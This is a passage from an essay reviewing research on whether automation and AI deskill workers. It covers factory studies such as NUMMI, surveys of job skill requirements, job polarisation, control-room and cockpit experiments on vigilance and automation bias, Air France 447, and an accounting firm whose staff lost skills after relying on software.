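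Managers decide which of these happens. Talking About Organizations' *Shoshana Zuboff* recounts that they often found that sharing the information threatened their authority, and used systems that could have informed workers to watch them instead. Zuboff also studied back offices where clerks entered data under close electronic monitoring. The Los Angeles Times' 1988 review of her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* reports that she expected managers, in the short term, to use the technology mainly to scrutinise workers.

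Woudhuysen complains that Zuboff's evidence is highly contradictory. Her theory partly predicts this, since she thought the same technology could lead either way. But that makes the theory hard to test, because it fits both employers who use the technology to inform their clerks and employers who use it to spy on them. The evidence from the mills shows that operators needed a new kind of understanding and that at least some acquired it, but not that employers usually had enough to gain from it to put up with better-informed workers.

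### The workers who held the stopwatch

Employers did gain at New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), a car plant in Fremont, California, that General Motors and Toyota ran together. General Motors had closed its own factory on the site in 1982, with absenteeism at about 25% and more than 700 grievances outstanding. NUMMI reopened it in 1984 under Toyota's system. About 85% of the workers it hired came from the old factory, and the same union represented them. Within two years NUMMI was the most productive car assembly plant in the United States, and absenteeism averaged 2.5%.

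Adler (1992), in *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*, interviewed 16 managers, workers, union officials and engineers to find out how this had happened. He found that NUMMI used time-and-motion study more thoroughly than General Motors had. The old plant had 82 industrial engineers to set the methods, but NUMMI had none because the workers set the methods themselves. Members of a team timed one another with a stopwatch, broke down the best performance into small steps and looked for ways to improve each one. Their team leader compared the result with the other shift's method, and everyone on both shifts then followed the best version to the second. Anyone could propose a change, but workers had to follow the existing standard until the plant adopted the change.

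Joel Smith, a union official, told Adler why the usual system worked badly. An engineer designed the job in an office and handed it to the foreman, who redesigned it. The worker nodded, then did it his own way when the foreman had gone. Nobody in charge knew how people actually did the job, so nobody could improve it or trace a fault to its cause. Ted Holman, a team leader, added that engineers missed small things, such as the height of the parts or the position of a hose, that only the person doing the job could see. Taylor had met the same problem at Midvale, where managers didn't know what the workers knew. He sent observers to collect the knowledge, whereas NUMMI asked the workers to write it down themselves.

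They had better reason to do so than Taylor's machinists. NUMMI had promised to avoid layoffs, so a worker who found a quicker method was less likely to put a colleague out of work. The stamping department's manager said his best line had gone from 240 pieces an hour to nearly 400 in two years, and credited over 90% of the increase to training and workers' suggestions. He also said NUMMI could adjust to a new line speed in four to six weeks, compared with six months to a year in a traditional plant. These are a manager's estimates, and NUMMI also had new managers and a Toyota-designed car, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from letting workers write the standards.

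The plant's success fits post-Taylorism less well than it first appears. Workers regained some of the planning of their work, but they had less freedom in carrying it out than at General Motors. Team members used judgement when their team analysed a job, then spent most of the shift repeating the procedure it had settled on. Adler judged that the variety of tasks was greater than before but still very low. Only about half the jobs rotated within teams as planned, and the plant had no programme to develop workers' skills beyond their team's duties.

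Adler called this "democratic Taylorism". He doubted that post-Taylorism would spread to car assembly in the foreseeable future, because the work was still mostly manual and needed only modest skill, and the firms competed mainly on cost. He expected post-Taylorism to suit industries with more automation or faster-changing products. NUMMI is therefore strong evidence that an employer can profit from workers' judgement without giving them highly skilled jobs.

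### Harder work and a routine periphery

Toyota's system became known as lean production because it keeps little stock and few spare workers. Its critics thought it got its results by making people work harder, and Adler's figures support them up to a point. General Motors had designed jobs to occupy an experienced worker for about 45 seconds of every minute. At NUMMI the norm was about 57 seconds, 27% more. Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter called the system "management by stress". They pointed out that the plant kept no regular replacements for absent workers, so team leaders filled in and had no time to help anyone else. Knuth Dohse, Ulrich Jürgens and Thomas Malsch called Toyota's methods "ultra-Taylorism" and thought they depended on managers having almost unlimited power.

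Some NUMMI workers agreed. Carlos Romero told Adler that he wouldn't report any spare seconds in his job, because managers would only fill them with more work. Taylor's men at Midvale had reasoned in the same way. Yet all the workers Adler interviewed, including the critics, preferred NUMMI to the old plant. This is some evidence in NUMMI's favour, although many of the workers had been unemployed for two years and were comparing NUMMI with one of General Motors' worst plants.

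The plant's managers were also under less pressure to push workers, because slow car sales had led it to cut its production schedule three times in 1987. Adler contrasts the plant with Mazda's in Flat Rock, Michigan, where headquarters demanded a very steep increase in output and the promised trust and respect disappeared.

Making a job harder doesn't in itself deskill it, but the extra work can take away the time people need to use their judgement. Bob Silva, a team leader and union critic, said that some teams were too overloaded to analyse their own jobs. In one of them, a supervisor had brought in the method that the night shift had worked out. Somebody else had again planned that team's work, although the planners were workers too.

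Another difficulty is that most of these researchers chose unusual workplaces. Adler warns that NUMMI's origins might be too unusual for other firms to copy. Volvo's plant at Uddevalla in Sweden, where small teams built whole cars, gave workers far broader jobs than NUMMI did. Adler and Robert Cole argued in 1993 that people at Uddevalla learned an impressive amount as individuals, but that the plant, unlike NUMMI, didn't turn this learning into better performance. A reply in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* objects that they gave no data on learning, which researchers have to measure over time. Volvo closed the plant in 1993, when it had more factories than it needed, so the closure doesn't settle who was right, though it suggests that a firm may not keep the arrangement that teaches its workers the most.

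Flexible firms also tended to keep routine jobs elsewhere. Friedman had already argued that employers offer responsible autonomy to the workers they most need and use direct control on the rest. Phenomenal World describes a similar pattern in the industries that replaced mass production. Large firms did break themselves up, as Piore and Sabel expected, but they relied on dependent subcontractors who competed against one another and carried most of the risk. Even Emilia-Romagna came to rely on cheap immigrant labour. Xu et al. argue that outsourcing and global supply chains divide workers into a skilled core and a low-skill periphery, and that employers in China often control workers by preventing them from acquiring skills.

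This makes it risky to judge the new model by the leading firms. If a company with 300 workers in skilled jobs and 700 in routine jobs moves 600 of the routine jobs to a subcontractor, the skilled share of its workforce rises from 30% to 75%, although nobody's job has become more skilled.

Jaros reports a survey of more than 4,000 firms in and around Australia by Craig Littler and Peter Innes, published in 2003. They found that some firms in insurance, banking and software were becoming more skilled, but that the main trend was towards low-skill, low-wage work. Firms that cut staff also lost the knowledge those workers had built up through long experience there. The survey is evidence against a general upskilling under flexible production, though workers who leave one firm may sometimes take their skills to another.

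### Who gets to use judgement, and how often

The post-Taylorists were right that machines seldom determine how employers divide work. In the early 1980s, Arndt Sorge and colleagues compared British and West German firms that used the same kind of computer-controlled machine tools. German firms more often let machinists write or edit the programs, while British firms more often gave programming to a planning office. Operating the same tool could therefore be a skilled job or a much simpler one, depending on how firms trained and organised their workers.

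It is a mistake to conclude from this that modern technology necessarily makes work more skilled. *Post Fordism the French regulation school and the work of John Mathews* (2020) criticises Mathews, who built on Piore and Sabel, for saying that political choices would shape the new era while relying on a deterministic theory. Vidal, drawing on a study of 31 American manufacturing firms in *The forces of production, lean production and management*, sees a lasting contradiction between what production requires and the social relations under which it takes place. The managers Zuboff studied faced a conflict of this kind, because better-informed operators were good for the mill but bad for the managers' authority.

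Even an employer who wants skilled operators may not give them enough practice. Suppose an automated plant runs day and night with five crews, and has two serious faults a year that the machinery can't handle. Each crew will face one every two and a half years on average. If engineers halve the number of faults, each crew will face one every five years. Operators must still be able to diagnose these faults, and their skill may matter even more if the remaining faults are the strangest ones, but they no longer learn how to do it by running the plant.

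## What surveys of jobs found, 1983–2025

Case studies could not settle whether technology deskills workers, because a machine shop and a chemical plant may show opposite results. To learn what happened to the typical job, researchers needed comparable information on thousands of jobs at different dates. In *Deciphering Prometheus* (1983), the American sociologist Kenneth Spenner reviewed attempts to collect this information. He found that case studies showed large rises and falls in skill, while studies of the whole workforce showed little net change.

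### How average skill can rise while every job gets easier

The average skill jobs require can change because the work within an occupation changes or because workers move between occupations. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, all engineers or machinists, and an expert rates the skill each job requires on a 100-point scale.

| Invented example | Engineers | Their score | Machinists | Their score | Average score |
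|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 48 |
| After | 50 | 75 | 50 | 35 | 55 |

Both occupations' scores have fallen by 5 points, but the average has risen by 7 because 30 of the 100 workers have moved to the occupation that scores 40 points higher, which adds 12 points. A researcher who scored the two occupations only once, at the start, would miss the drop within each one and report a rise of 12.

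American researchers relied mainly on the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which government analysts visited workplaces and rated how complex each occupation was. *Job Skill Requirements* (Handel, 2020) explains that the visits were too expensive to repeat, so the 1977 ratings received only one partial update, in 1991. Nearly all the trend studies that used these ratings therefore measured how occupations grew or shrank and missed most changes in the work within each occupation.

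Spenner had tried to avoid this problem in 1979 by comparing the ratings of more than 500 occupations in the 1965 and 1977 editions. He found very little change, and perhaps a slight rise in skill. But the 1977 edition reused much of the earlier material, so the comparison may have missed some real changes. When he reviewed the American studies again in 1988, none that measured skill independently had found deskilling overall, and most suggested a modest rise.

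### Asking the workers

*Trends In Direct Measures Of Job Skill Requirements* (Handel, 2000) used surveys that asked American workers how much schooling their own jobs required and how long an average person would take to learn them. In 1969, a quarter said eight years of schooling was enough. The share of jobs that required less than a full high-school education fell by 1.9 percentage points a year between 1969 and 1977, and by 1.5 points a year in a separate survey covering 1976 to 1985. Handel found no evidence of deskilling within any of five broad groups of occupations. Upgrading was fastest in craft, factory and service work, mainly because the least demanding jobs disappeared.

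The answers about learning time are less encouraging, because they hardly changed between 1976 and 1985, and about a quarter of jobs still took less than a month to learn. Broad groups such as "craft workers", which includes both bricklayers and electricians, also hide some movement between occupations. When asked how much schooling their job required, people may partly have reported their own, since the two were strongly correlated (about 0.7).

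This last problem is worse for studies that treat workers' education as a direct measure of skill. According to Jaros, Adler did this in 2004 when he argued that work had upskilled over the long run. Part of his evidence was that high-school graduates had risen from about 6% of Americans in the early 1900s to over 80%. But Handel notes that taxi drivers' average schooling rose along with everyone else's, even though their work had changed slowly.

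Britain has better data on the jobs themselves. The sociologist Duncan Gallie analysed a 1986 survey of about 6,000 people in six local labour markets, including Coventry and Swindon. In his 1991 results, 52% said the skill they used at work had increased over the previous five years, and 9% said it had fallen. Some of the increases probably came from promotions, because people were comparing their present job with what they did five years before. Unskilled and semi-skilled manual workers reported increases less often than managers and professionals, so the skill gap between these groups may have widened.

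Gallie later worked with Alan Felstead and Francis Green on surveys that asked a new sample of workers each time what their jobs required, so the comparisons didn't rely on people's memories. The share of jobs that required no qualifications from a new applicant fell from 38% in 1986 to 27% in 2001, while the share that required a degree rose from 10% to 17%. But the share of employees with a great deal of influence over how they did their tasks fell from 57% in 1992 to 43% in 2001.

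British jobs therefore came to demand more knowledge while giving workers less discretion. These figures support Spenner's recommendation to measure the complexity of work separately from workers' control over it, because a single score would have averaged the gain in knowledge with the loss of discretion, which matter for different reasons. On this evidence, Braverman was closer to the truth about control than about knowledge. The National Research Council's *The Changing Nature of Work* (1999) also described the question of whether technology upskills or downskills manual workers overall as too narrow.

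Changing job titles can create a false trend too. Suppose an office gives its two most skilled clerks the title of manager. The average skill of its clerks falls, and if the new managers are less skilled than the old ones, the average skill of its managers falls as well, though nobody's work has changed. *The Upgrading and Downgrading of Occupations* (1988) criticises case studies of clerical deskilling for overlooking such shifts in the boundaries between occupations.

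### Routine tasks

Surveys of this kind could show that skill requirements were rising, but not why. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed an explanation based on the tasks that computers can do. A conventional computer follows explicit instructions, so it can take over a task only if a programmer can write down the rules. The economists called such tasks routine. Adding up invoices and tightening the same bolt all day are both routine. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault is non-routine, and so is cleaning a cluttered room, which most people find easy but can't reduce to rules.

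As computers get cheaper, employers use them instead of people for routine tasks. Cheaper computing also makes some non-routine work more valuable, because an analyst can do more when calculations cost almost nothing. The model therefore predicted that industries with a lot of routine work would buy the most computers and shift their workers towards non-routine tasks.

Autor, Levy and Murnane tested this by combining the *Dictionary*'s ratings with employment data for 1960 to 1998. They found that industries that computerised faster also moved faster from routine work to analytical and interpersonal work. They estimated that their model could account for about 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that 60% came from changes within occupations, which they measured by comparing the 1977 and 1991 ratings.

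Later evidence mostly supports the decline of routine work, though the size of the decline depends on how researchers measure it. Autor and Thompson had an AI model classify the tasks in American job descriptions, and found that routine tasks fell from 50% of the total in 1977 to 32% in 2018. When they weighted occupations by employment, the share fell only from 42% to 36%. Enghin Atalay and colleagues counted words in decades of newspaper job adverts and found that much of the change happened within occupations. They wrote for the World Economic Forum (2020) that earlier research had significantly understated how much American work had changed.

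Less routine work doesn't necessarily mean more skilled work, however. Clerks and machine operators, who do much of the routine work, tend to earn middling wages. Non-routine jobs include well-paid professions as well as cleaning and care work. In 2007 Maarten Goos and Alan Manning showed that since the 1970s British employment had grown in the best-paid and worst-paid jobs and shrunk in the middle, a pattern known as job polarisation. Researchers found similar patterns in the United States and much of Europe. A bookkeeper who loses her job to a computer and becomes a care assistant has moved into non-routine work, but probably into a job that needs less formal training.

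Studies of polarisation usually rank jobs by pay, which is an unreliable guide to skill. Handel points out that if factory workers lose their union and their wages fall, middle-skill jobs will seem to have disappeared even if the same people are doing the same work.

Wages were also hard to reconcile with the routine-task model. Employment in occupations with many routine tasks fell, as the model predicted, but wages often didn't. If computers had simply reduced demand for these workers, their pay should have fallen too.

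### Which tasks the computer takes

Autor and Thompson explain this by distinguishing jobs that lose expert tasks from jobs that lose inexpert ones. They assume that an expert can do simpler tasks but a novice can't do expert ones, and that a worker must do all the tasks that remain in a job. So when a job loses its expert tasks, more people can do it and its pay falls, while losing the easier tasks has the opposite effect.

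They illustrate this with two kinds of clerk whose work was largely routine in 1980. Computers took over the accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them with more problem-solving. Computers also took over the inventory clerks' routine tasks, such as working out prices, but these had been among the harder parts of their job, so they were left mostly with counting, weighing and stocking.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
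|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million (−31%) | $13.07 | $18.17 (+39%) |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million (+175%) | $14.30 | $12.43 (−13%) |

To see whether the pattern held across 303 occupations, they scored the expertise in each task by the rarity of the words in its description, on the theory that specialists develop their own vocabulary. "Luminance", for instance, is almost 1,000 times rarer than "color". They then matched the tasks in the 1977 *Dictionary* with those in the 2018 version of its successor, O*NET. They counted a task as removed if it had no close match in the new list, and as added if it appeared only there.

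Wages grew faster and employment grew more slowly in occupations whose tasks came to require more expertise, as the theory predicts. An increase in expertise of one standard deviation (roughly the typical gap between an occupation and the average) went with about 18% higher pay. An increase one-tenth as large went with about 5% lower employment over a decade, relative to other occupations with the same change in the number of tasks.

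The scores are crude. Devising physical tests of materials is expert work, but it gets a low score because its description uses ordinary words. "Mop" looked like an expert word until the scores were adjusted with a list of words that young children know. Managers' duties are so vaguely worded that, among managers, higher scores went with slightly lower pay. Changes in expertise also explained only about 4% of the differences in wage growth that remained after accounting for the broad type of occupation and the number of tasks.

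There is another possible explanation for the accounting clerks too. As Autor and Thompson acknowledge, firms may have needed fewer of them because each could do more. The theory also assumes that some work always remains for people to do, so it fits badly for occupations where little work remained. Autor and Thompson repeated their employment analysis without four occupations, including telephone operators, because these had lost so many jobs.

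Their results help explain why Spenner's two kinds of evidence disagreed. Across the workforce, changes in tasks raised the expertise required within occupations by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. But required expertise rose for some workers, such as accounting clerks, and fell for others, such as inventory clerks, so a study of a single occupation could have found either upskilling or deskilling.

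### Jobs exposed to AI

The routine-task model is less useful for predicting what AI will do, because a language model can draft a letter or summarise a contract without anyone writing down the rules. The distinction between expert and inexpert tasks still applies. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that policy debates focus on which jobs AI will eliminate, but that its effects on pay and employment also depend on which tasks it takes over. To predict AI's effect on junior lawyers, for example, we would need to know whether it will take over their easier or harder tasks.

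There is little direct measurement so far of how AI affects the skill that jobs require. The consultancy PwC reports in its *AI Jobs Barometer* (2025) that between 2019 and 2024 the share of job adverts requiring a degree fell from 66% to 59% in occupations where AI mostly assists people, and from 53% to 44% in occupations where it can mostly replace their tasks. This might mean that AI has taken over expert tasks, but degree requirements fell in other jobs too, and more than half of the period came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Researchers have more data on employment, including among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, but a fall in employment doesn't show whether the remaining work became harder.

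Adverts are also a poor record of what jobs require. Handel reports that managers, professionals and technical workers accounted for about 60% of the online adverts in one American database but 38% of workers. In the same database, 65% of adverts for administrative assistants asked for a degree, but 19% of the people in that job had one. A drop in degree requirements may therefore mean only that employers have become more realistic.

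Job adverts for familiar occupations may also miss new kinds of work. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that new work in the United States since the Second World War has tended to need scarce expertise and to pay more for it. AI may well create such jobs, but we can't infer from that history how many there will be or who will be able to do them.

Even perfect data on jobs would not show whether the workers are skilled. The studies Handel reviews "rate the job, not the person", so they can detect job deskilling but not skill decay. For example, an accounting clerk's job may demand more judgement than it did in 1980, even though the clerk has forgotten how to reconcile the accounts herself. Autor and Thompson couldn't confidently tell how much of the change in pay came from employers paying the same kind of worker differently and how much came from employers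 hiring different people.

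## People who watch automation: control rooms, cockpits and an accounts office, 1983–2023

Psychologists who studied control rooms and cockpits could test operators in simulators, so their work gives better evidence of whether people are losing their skills than surveys of jobs, which can't show this. They tested operators because, when an automatic system fails in a chemical plant or an aircraft, the person who has to take over may not have done the work by hand for months.

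In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its operators, even though they get fewer chances to develop and maintain their skills. She drew on other people's studies rather than a new experiment, so several of her claims were predictions.

### The job that automation leaves

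Designers often automate a process because they think operators are unreliable. Bainbridge replied that designers make mistakes too, and that these mistakes can be a major source of trouble in running a plant. Operators also get whatever tasks designers couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks may not add up to a sensible job, and designers may have given little thought to what operators need to do them well.

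The operator's remaining work is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge thought people were bad at watching because they can't attend for long to a display on which almost nothing happens. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

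Monitoring is also hard in principle. Employers install computers because computers decide faster than people and take more into account, so the operator can't check each decision in real time. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If her employer bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear what standard she should use. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That overstates the difficulty when an answer is easier to check than to produce. In the programming experiment, for example, two test entries were enough to expose the faulty billing code. But many control-room decisions can't be checked so easily.

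Taking over requires a different kind of skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the process swing around the target. Bainbridge thought that an experienced operator who had only been watching might become a beginner again, because people lose their feel for how much to adjust and when. Yet the operator has to take over when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal.

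She also needs to understand the process well enough to work out what has gone wrong. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have that experience. This amounts to skill decay in the first generation of operators and never-skilling, or not acquiring the skills at all, in the next.

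Even a skilled operator needs time to find out what the process is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, which nobody can do in an emergency. Bainbridge therefore thought an operator is a useful backup only when there are several minutes to work out the problem. Plants that can shut down cheaply should do so automatically, but this is harder to apply to aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air. Failures that develop in seconds need an automatic response.

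Operators seem to have understood this. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. She thought that jobs spent only watching were among the worst, because they were boring but carried responsibility, and gave people no chance to maintain the skills they needed. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

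### Why people miss what they are watching for

Bainbridge's claim about watching rests on experiments that Norman Mackworth ran for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War. The air force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. Mackworth sat people in front of a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one step a second. Twelve times every half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the person had to press a key. People missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and just over a quarter in each of the next three.

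Psychologists call the decline in people's ability to detect signals over a long watch the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge cited Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour. Mackworth's results were less dramatic, as people still caught nearly three quarters of the signals after two hours. He also found that people kept up their performance if he told them how they were doing, or if they alternated half-hours of watching and rest. Operators can take breaks, but if the plant is reliable, they rarely find out whether they would have caught a fault.

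In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied volunteers who, unlike Mackworth's, had other tasks to do and a machine to help them. In a simple flight simulation, the volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, and the volunteers had to catch it. Its reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

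The volunteers caught about 33% of the faults the automation missed when its reliability was constant, and about 82% when it varied. Parasuraman and his colleagues called the constant-reliability group's behaviour complacency, meaning that people check a machine too little because it has behaved consistently. It developed within a few short sessions, but largely disappeared when volunteers in a second experiment had only the engine to watch. Complacency may therefore be partly a reasonable choice by busy people about where to look, though the choice is wrong when the machine fails.

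Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias in 1999, also with a simulated flight. They told 80 students that the instruments were completely accurate, and gave half of them an automated aid that alerted them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

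Students in a simulator have little to lose by trusting the machine, but Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had found both kinds of error in experienced airline pilots a year earlier. Researchers later looked for the same errors in doctors who read scans with AI.

The participants in these experiments missed things because of where they directed their attention and whom or what they believed, not because their skills had decayed. They had just learned their tasks and could do them, as the students without an aid showed. Retraining an operator in how the process works may therefore do little to help her catch more problems if she misses them because she has stopped looking.

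### What people forget, and how quickly

The other half of Bainbridge's argument was that operators would lose skills they didn't use. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 53 articles on people who had learned a skill and then stopped practising it. The loss was close to zero immediately after training, but averaged 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who was average at the end of training would now do worse than about 92% of trainees did then.

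Physical skills lasted better than mental ones. It is harder to say how quickly a professional would forget, because in many of the studies people learned an unfamiliar task just for the study and then stopped doing it completely. Someone with ten years' experience who still watches the work every day should forget more slowly, but we can't tell how much more slowly from the average of these studies.

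An older experiment found the same difference between physical and mental skills in flying. In 1971 Robert Mengelkoch and colleagues reported on pilots they had trained to fly on instruments and then kept from flying for four months. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the next steps and doing calculations in their heads.

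Airline pilots let computers do much of their flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots with an average of almost 18,000 hours of flying experience in a NASA simulator of the Boeing 747-400. All said they had practised flying and navigating with basic instruments a great deal during their training. Only two still flew at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to move the controls turned off, and none still practised navigating without the flight computer.

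The pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills. Casner and colleagues found no reliable difference between flying by hand and using the autopilot during arrival and approach. Pilots had more trouble in the busy few minutes when they had to break off a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown versions of this maneuver, they strayed more than 10 knots from 12 of their 32 assigned speeds.

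The pilots did much worse at navigation. The flight computer normally tracks the plane's position and starts each new leg of the route by itself. Without it, only one of the 16 pilots got through the arrival, approach and climb without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the permitted height. Almost all of them could still tune in a radio beacon and fly to it, so they hadn't forgotten how to use the equipment. They had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, a task Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

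Casner and colleagues then switched off the warnings that tell pilots an instrument has failed, and made three instruments go wrong.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Worked out the problem | Strayed from height or heading, or set off the stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Heading indicator is skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
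| All airspeed readings are wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The pilots almost always noticed an error and usually diagnosed it, but many didn't correct it in time. Five pilots didn't check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned height. The airspeed failure is the most worrying. A wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and a device shakes the controls to warn the pilot when the plane gets close to that point. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false airspeed until the controls shook, and eight set off the warning at least four times.

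Pilots who said their airline had them practise with puzzling instrument readings did no better than other pilots, perhaps because they always rehearsed the same few failures.

Casner and colleagues also asked pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about, to learn how they used the attention that automation freed. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was on, and about 7% of the time when they flew by hand with only basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76).

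Casner and colleagues favour the explanation that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow along while the computer navigates, and lose them if they think about something else. Another possibility is that easily distracted people make more mistakes regardless of how much they remember, and 16 pilots are too few to separate the two explanations. Automation can also free people to think about the flight. Bainbridge cites a 1981 study in which pilots using an autopilot planned more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, but less deeply when conditions outside were abnormal.

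The 747 pilots hadn't taken the same tests earlier in their careers, so we don't know how far they had declined. The test was also harsher than a real flight, because the co-pilot was told not to point out mistakes. Still, the results agree with those from 1971, and they support Bainbridge's claim about knowledge better than her claim about manual skill.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. AeroSafety World (2012) reports that the plane went from normal cruising flight into the sea within four and a half minutes.

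French investigators recovered the flight recorders after 23 months and concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected, which left two co-pilots to fly by hand while the captain rested. One of them pulled the nose up sharply. In less than a minute the plane was outside the limits of safe flight, and it then stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. In DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012), the chief investigator, Alain Bouillard, says the co-pilots never understood they were in a stall.

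The investigators traced this partly to training. Neither co-pilot had practised flying a real aircraft by hand at high altitude, or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, knowing the warning was coming. At cruising height a plane flies much closer to its stalling point, so a pilot has to be gentler with the controls.

The investigators also criticised the cockpit. The crew got no message that the speed readings disagreed. The stall warning cut out whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, even though the plane was still stalling. Another display may have led the pilot to think he was doing the right thing. Crews in earlier incidents had also tended to dismiss stall warnings as false alarms, so the investigators thought a different crew might well have ignored the first warning on this flight too.

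The investigators found that the pilots had never had the relevant training, which is a different problem from skill decay. They also said that training practices at the time limited pilots' ability to acquire or maintain basic flying skills, but they had no measurements to show that these two pilots had once been better.

Commentators have gone further and blamed lost skill. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, say that the aviation field has identified pilots' loss of skill as a key reason for crashes, citing a 2017 analysis of Air France 447 by Nick Oliver and colleagues. The journalist William Langewiesche argued in *Vanity Fair* in 2014 that automation had left ordinary airline pilots less able to cope with a crisis. They may well be right about pilots in general, but surprise, missing training and a confusing cockpit could have caused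 the Air France 447 crash even if neither pilot had lost any skill.

The accident is better evidence for Bainbridge's point about time. She thought a person could take over if the process could be left alone for several minutes while they worked out what was happening, but these pilots had less than one minute.

### Less practice, safer flights

Flying became much safer over the decades in which pilots handed more of their work to computers. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by a factor of about 39, from 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Not all of the improvement came from automation, because better engines, weather forecasts and crew training also helped.

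This improvement could have happened even if pilots got worse at flying by hand, because they now have to rescue the plane less often. Fewer failures can outweigh a worse response to each one, as with the out-of-practice checker whose employer bought a better AI. Removing the automation just to give pilots more practice would be perverse.

But crews who stay in practice should handle the remaining emergencies better. So regulators can reasonably welcome cockpit automation while urging airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, as American regulators have done since 2013.

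### The accountants who lost their software

A pilot who has lost track of her position will probably find out within minutes, but in an office it can take years for anyone to notice that a skill has gone. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues came across such a case by accident while interviewing staff at a Northern European accounting firm about automation. The firm, which they call AccComp, had nearly 1,000 employees and kept the books for other companies.

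Part of the work was accounting for fixed assets, such as machinery and buildings. When a company buys a machine, its accountants spread the cost over several years. The tax rules may spread it differently, so someone has to track the gap between the two sets of figures. The rules change often, and an error left uncorrected for several years is hard to trace.

In 2008 AccComp bought specialised software for this. It calculated the figures, produced reports that looked just like the tax office's own form, and suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. Its makers updated it whenever the law changed. The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports, but they gradually stopped checking them. One of them, Mary, said she simply copied and pasted the suggested answers. The software could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations.

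In 2015 the managers replaced the software with a general accounting system so that the whole firm would use the same one. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, and the managers didn't realise how much the accountants had come to depend on the old software. The accountant responsible for keeping her colleagues' knowledge up to date was unhappy with the decision and soon left.

Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the difference between the accounting and tax figures, a step the old software had done automatically. Amy, another accountant, said they "didn't even know" the software did this or that somebody needed to. AccComp had to call in consultants from the software's maker to correct the figures.

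Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle. The software worked so well that the accountants had little reason to follow what it was doing, and their managers had little reason to make them. As the accountants forgot how to do the work by hand, they came to depend on the software even more. After seven years they no longer knew what to check, having behaved much like Parasuraman's volunteers, who stopped checking a consistent machine within a few sessions.

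The case is weaker evidence of how much any one person forgot. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, only four of whom had lost skill themselves, and relied on their memories rather than testing them. Amy and Mary had joined the department around the time the software arrived, and had never known the difficult parts of the work as well as Sue, a longer-serving colleague. They had probably never learned some of what they didn't know in 2015, so the case seems to combine skill decay with never-skilling.

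The accountants recovered by studying the tax rules and the old software's manual, and by using spreadsheets to work out how the software had made its calculations. AccComp also made training compulsory and had them write their own manuals. By the middle of 2017 their skills were clearly improving. The software had never failed, and the trouble began when managers removed it because they assumed the accountants could still do the work themselves.

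## Whether professionals catch the errors of decision aids, 2004–2026

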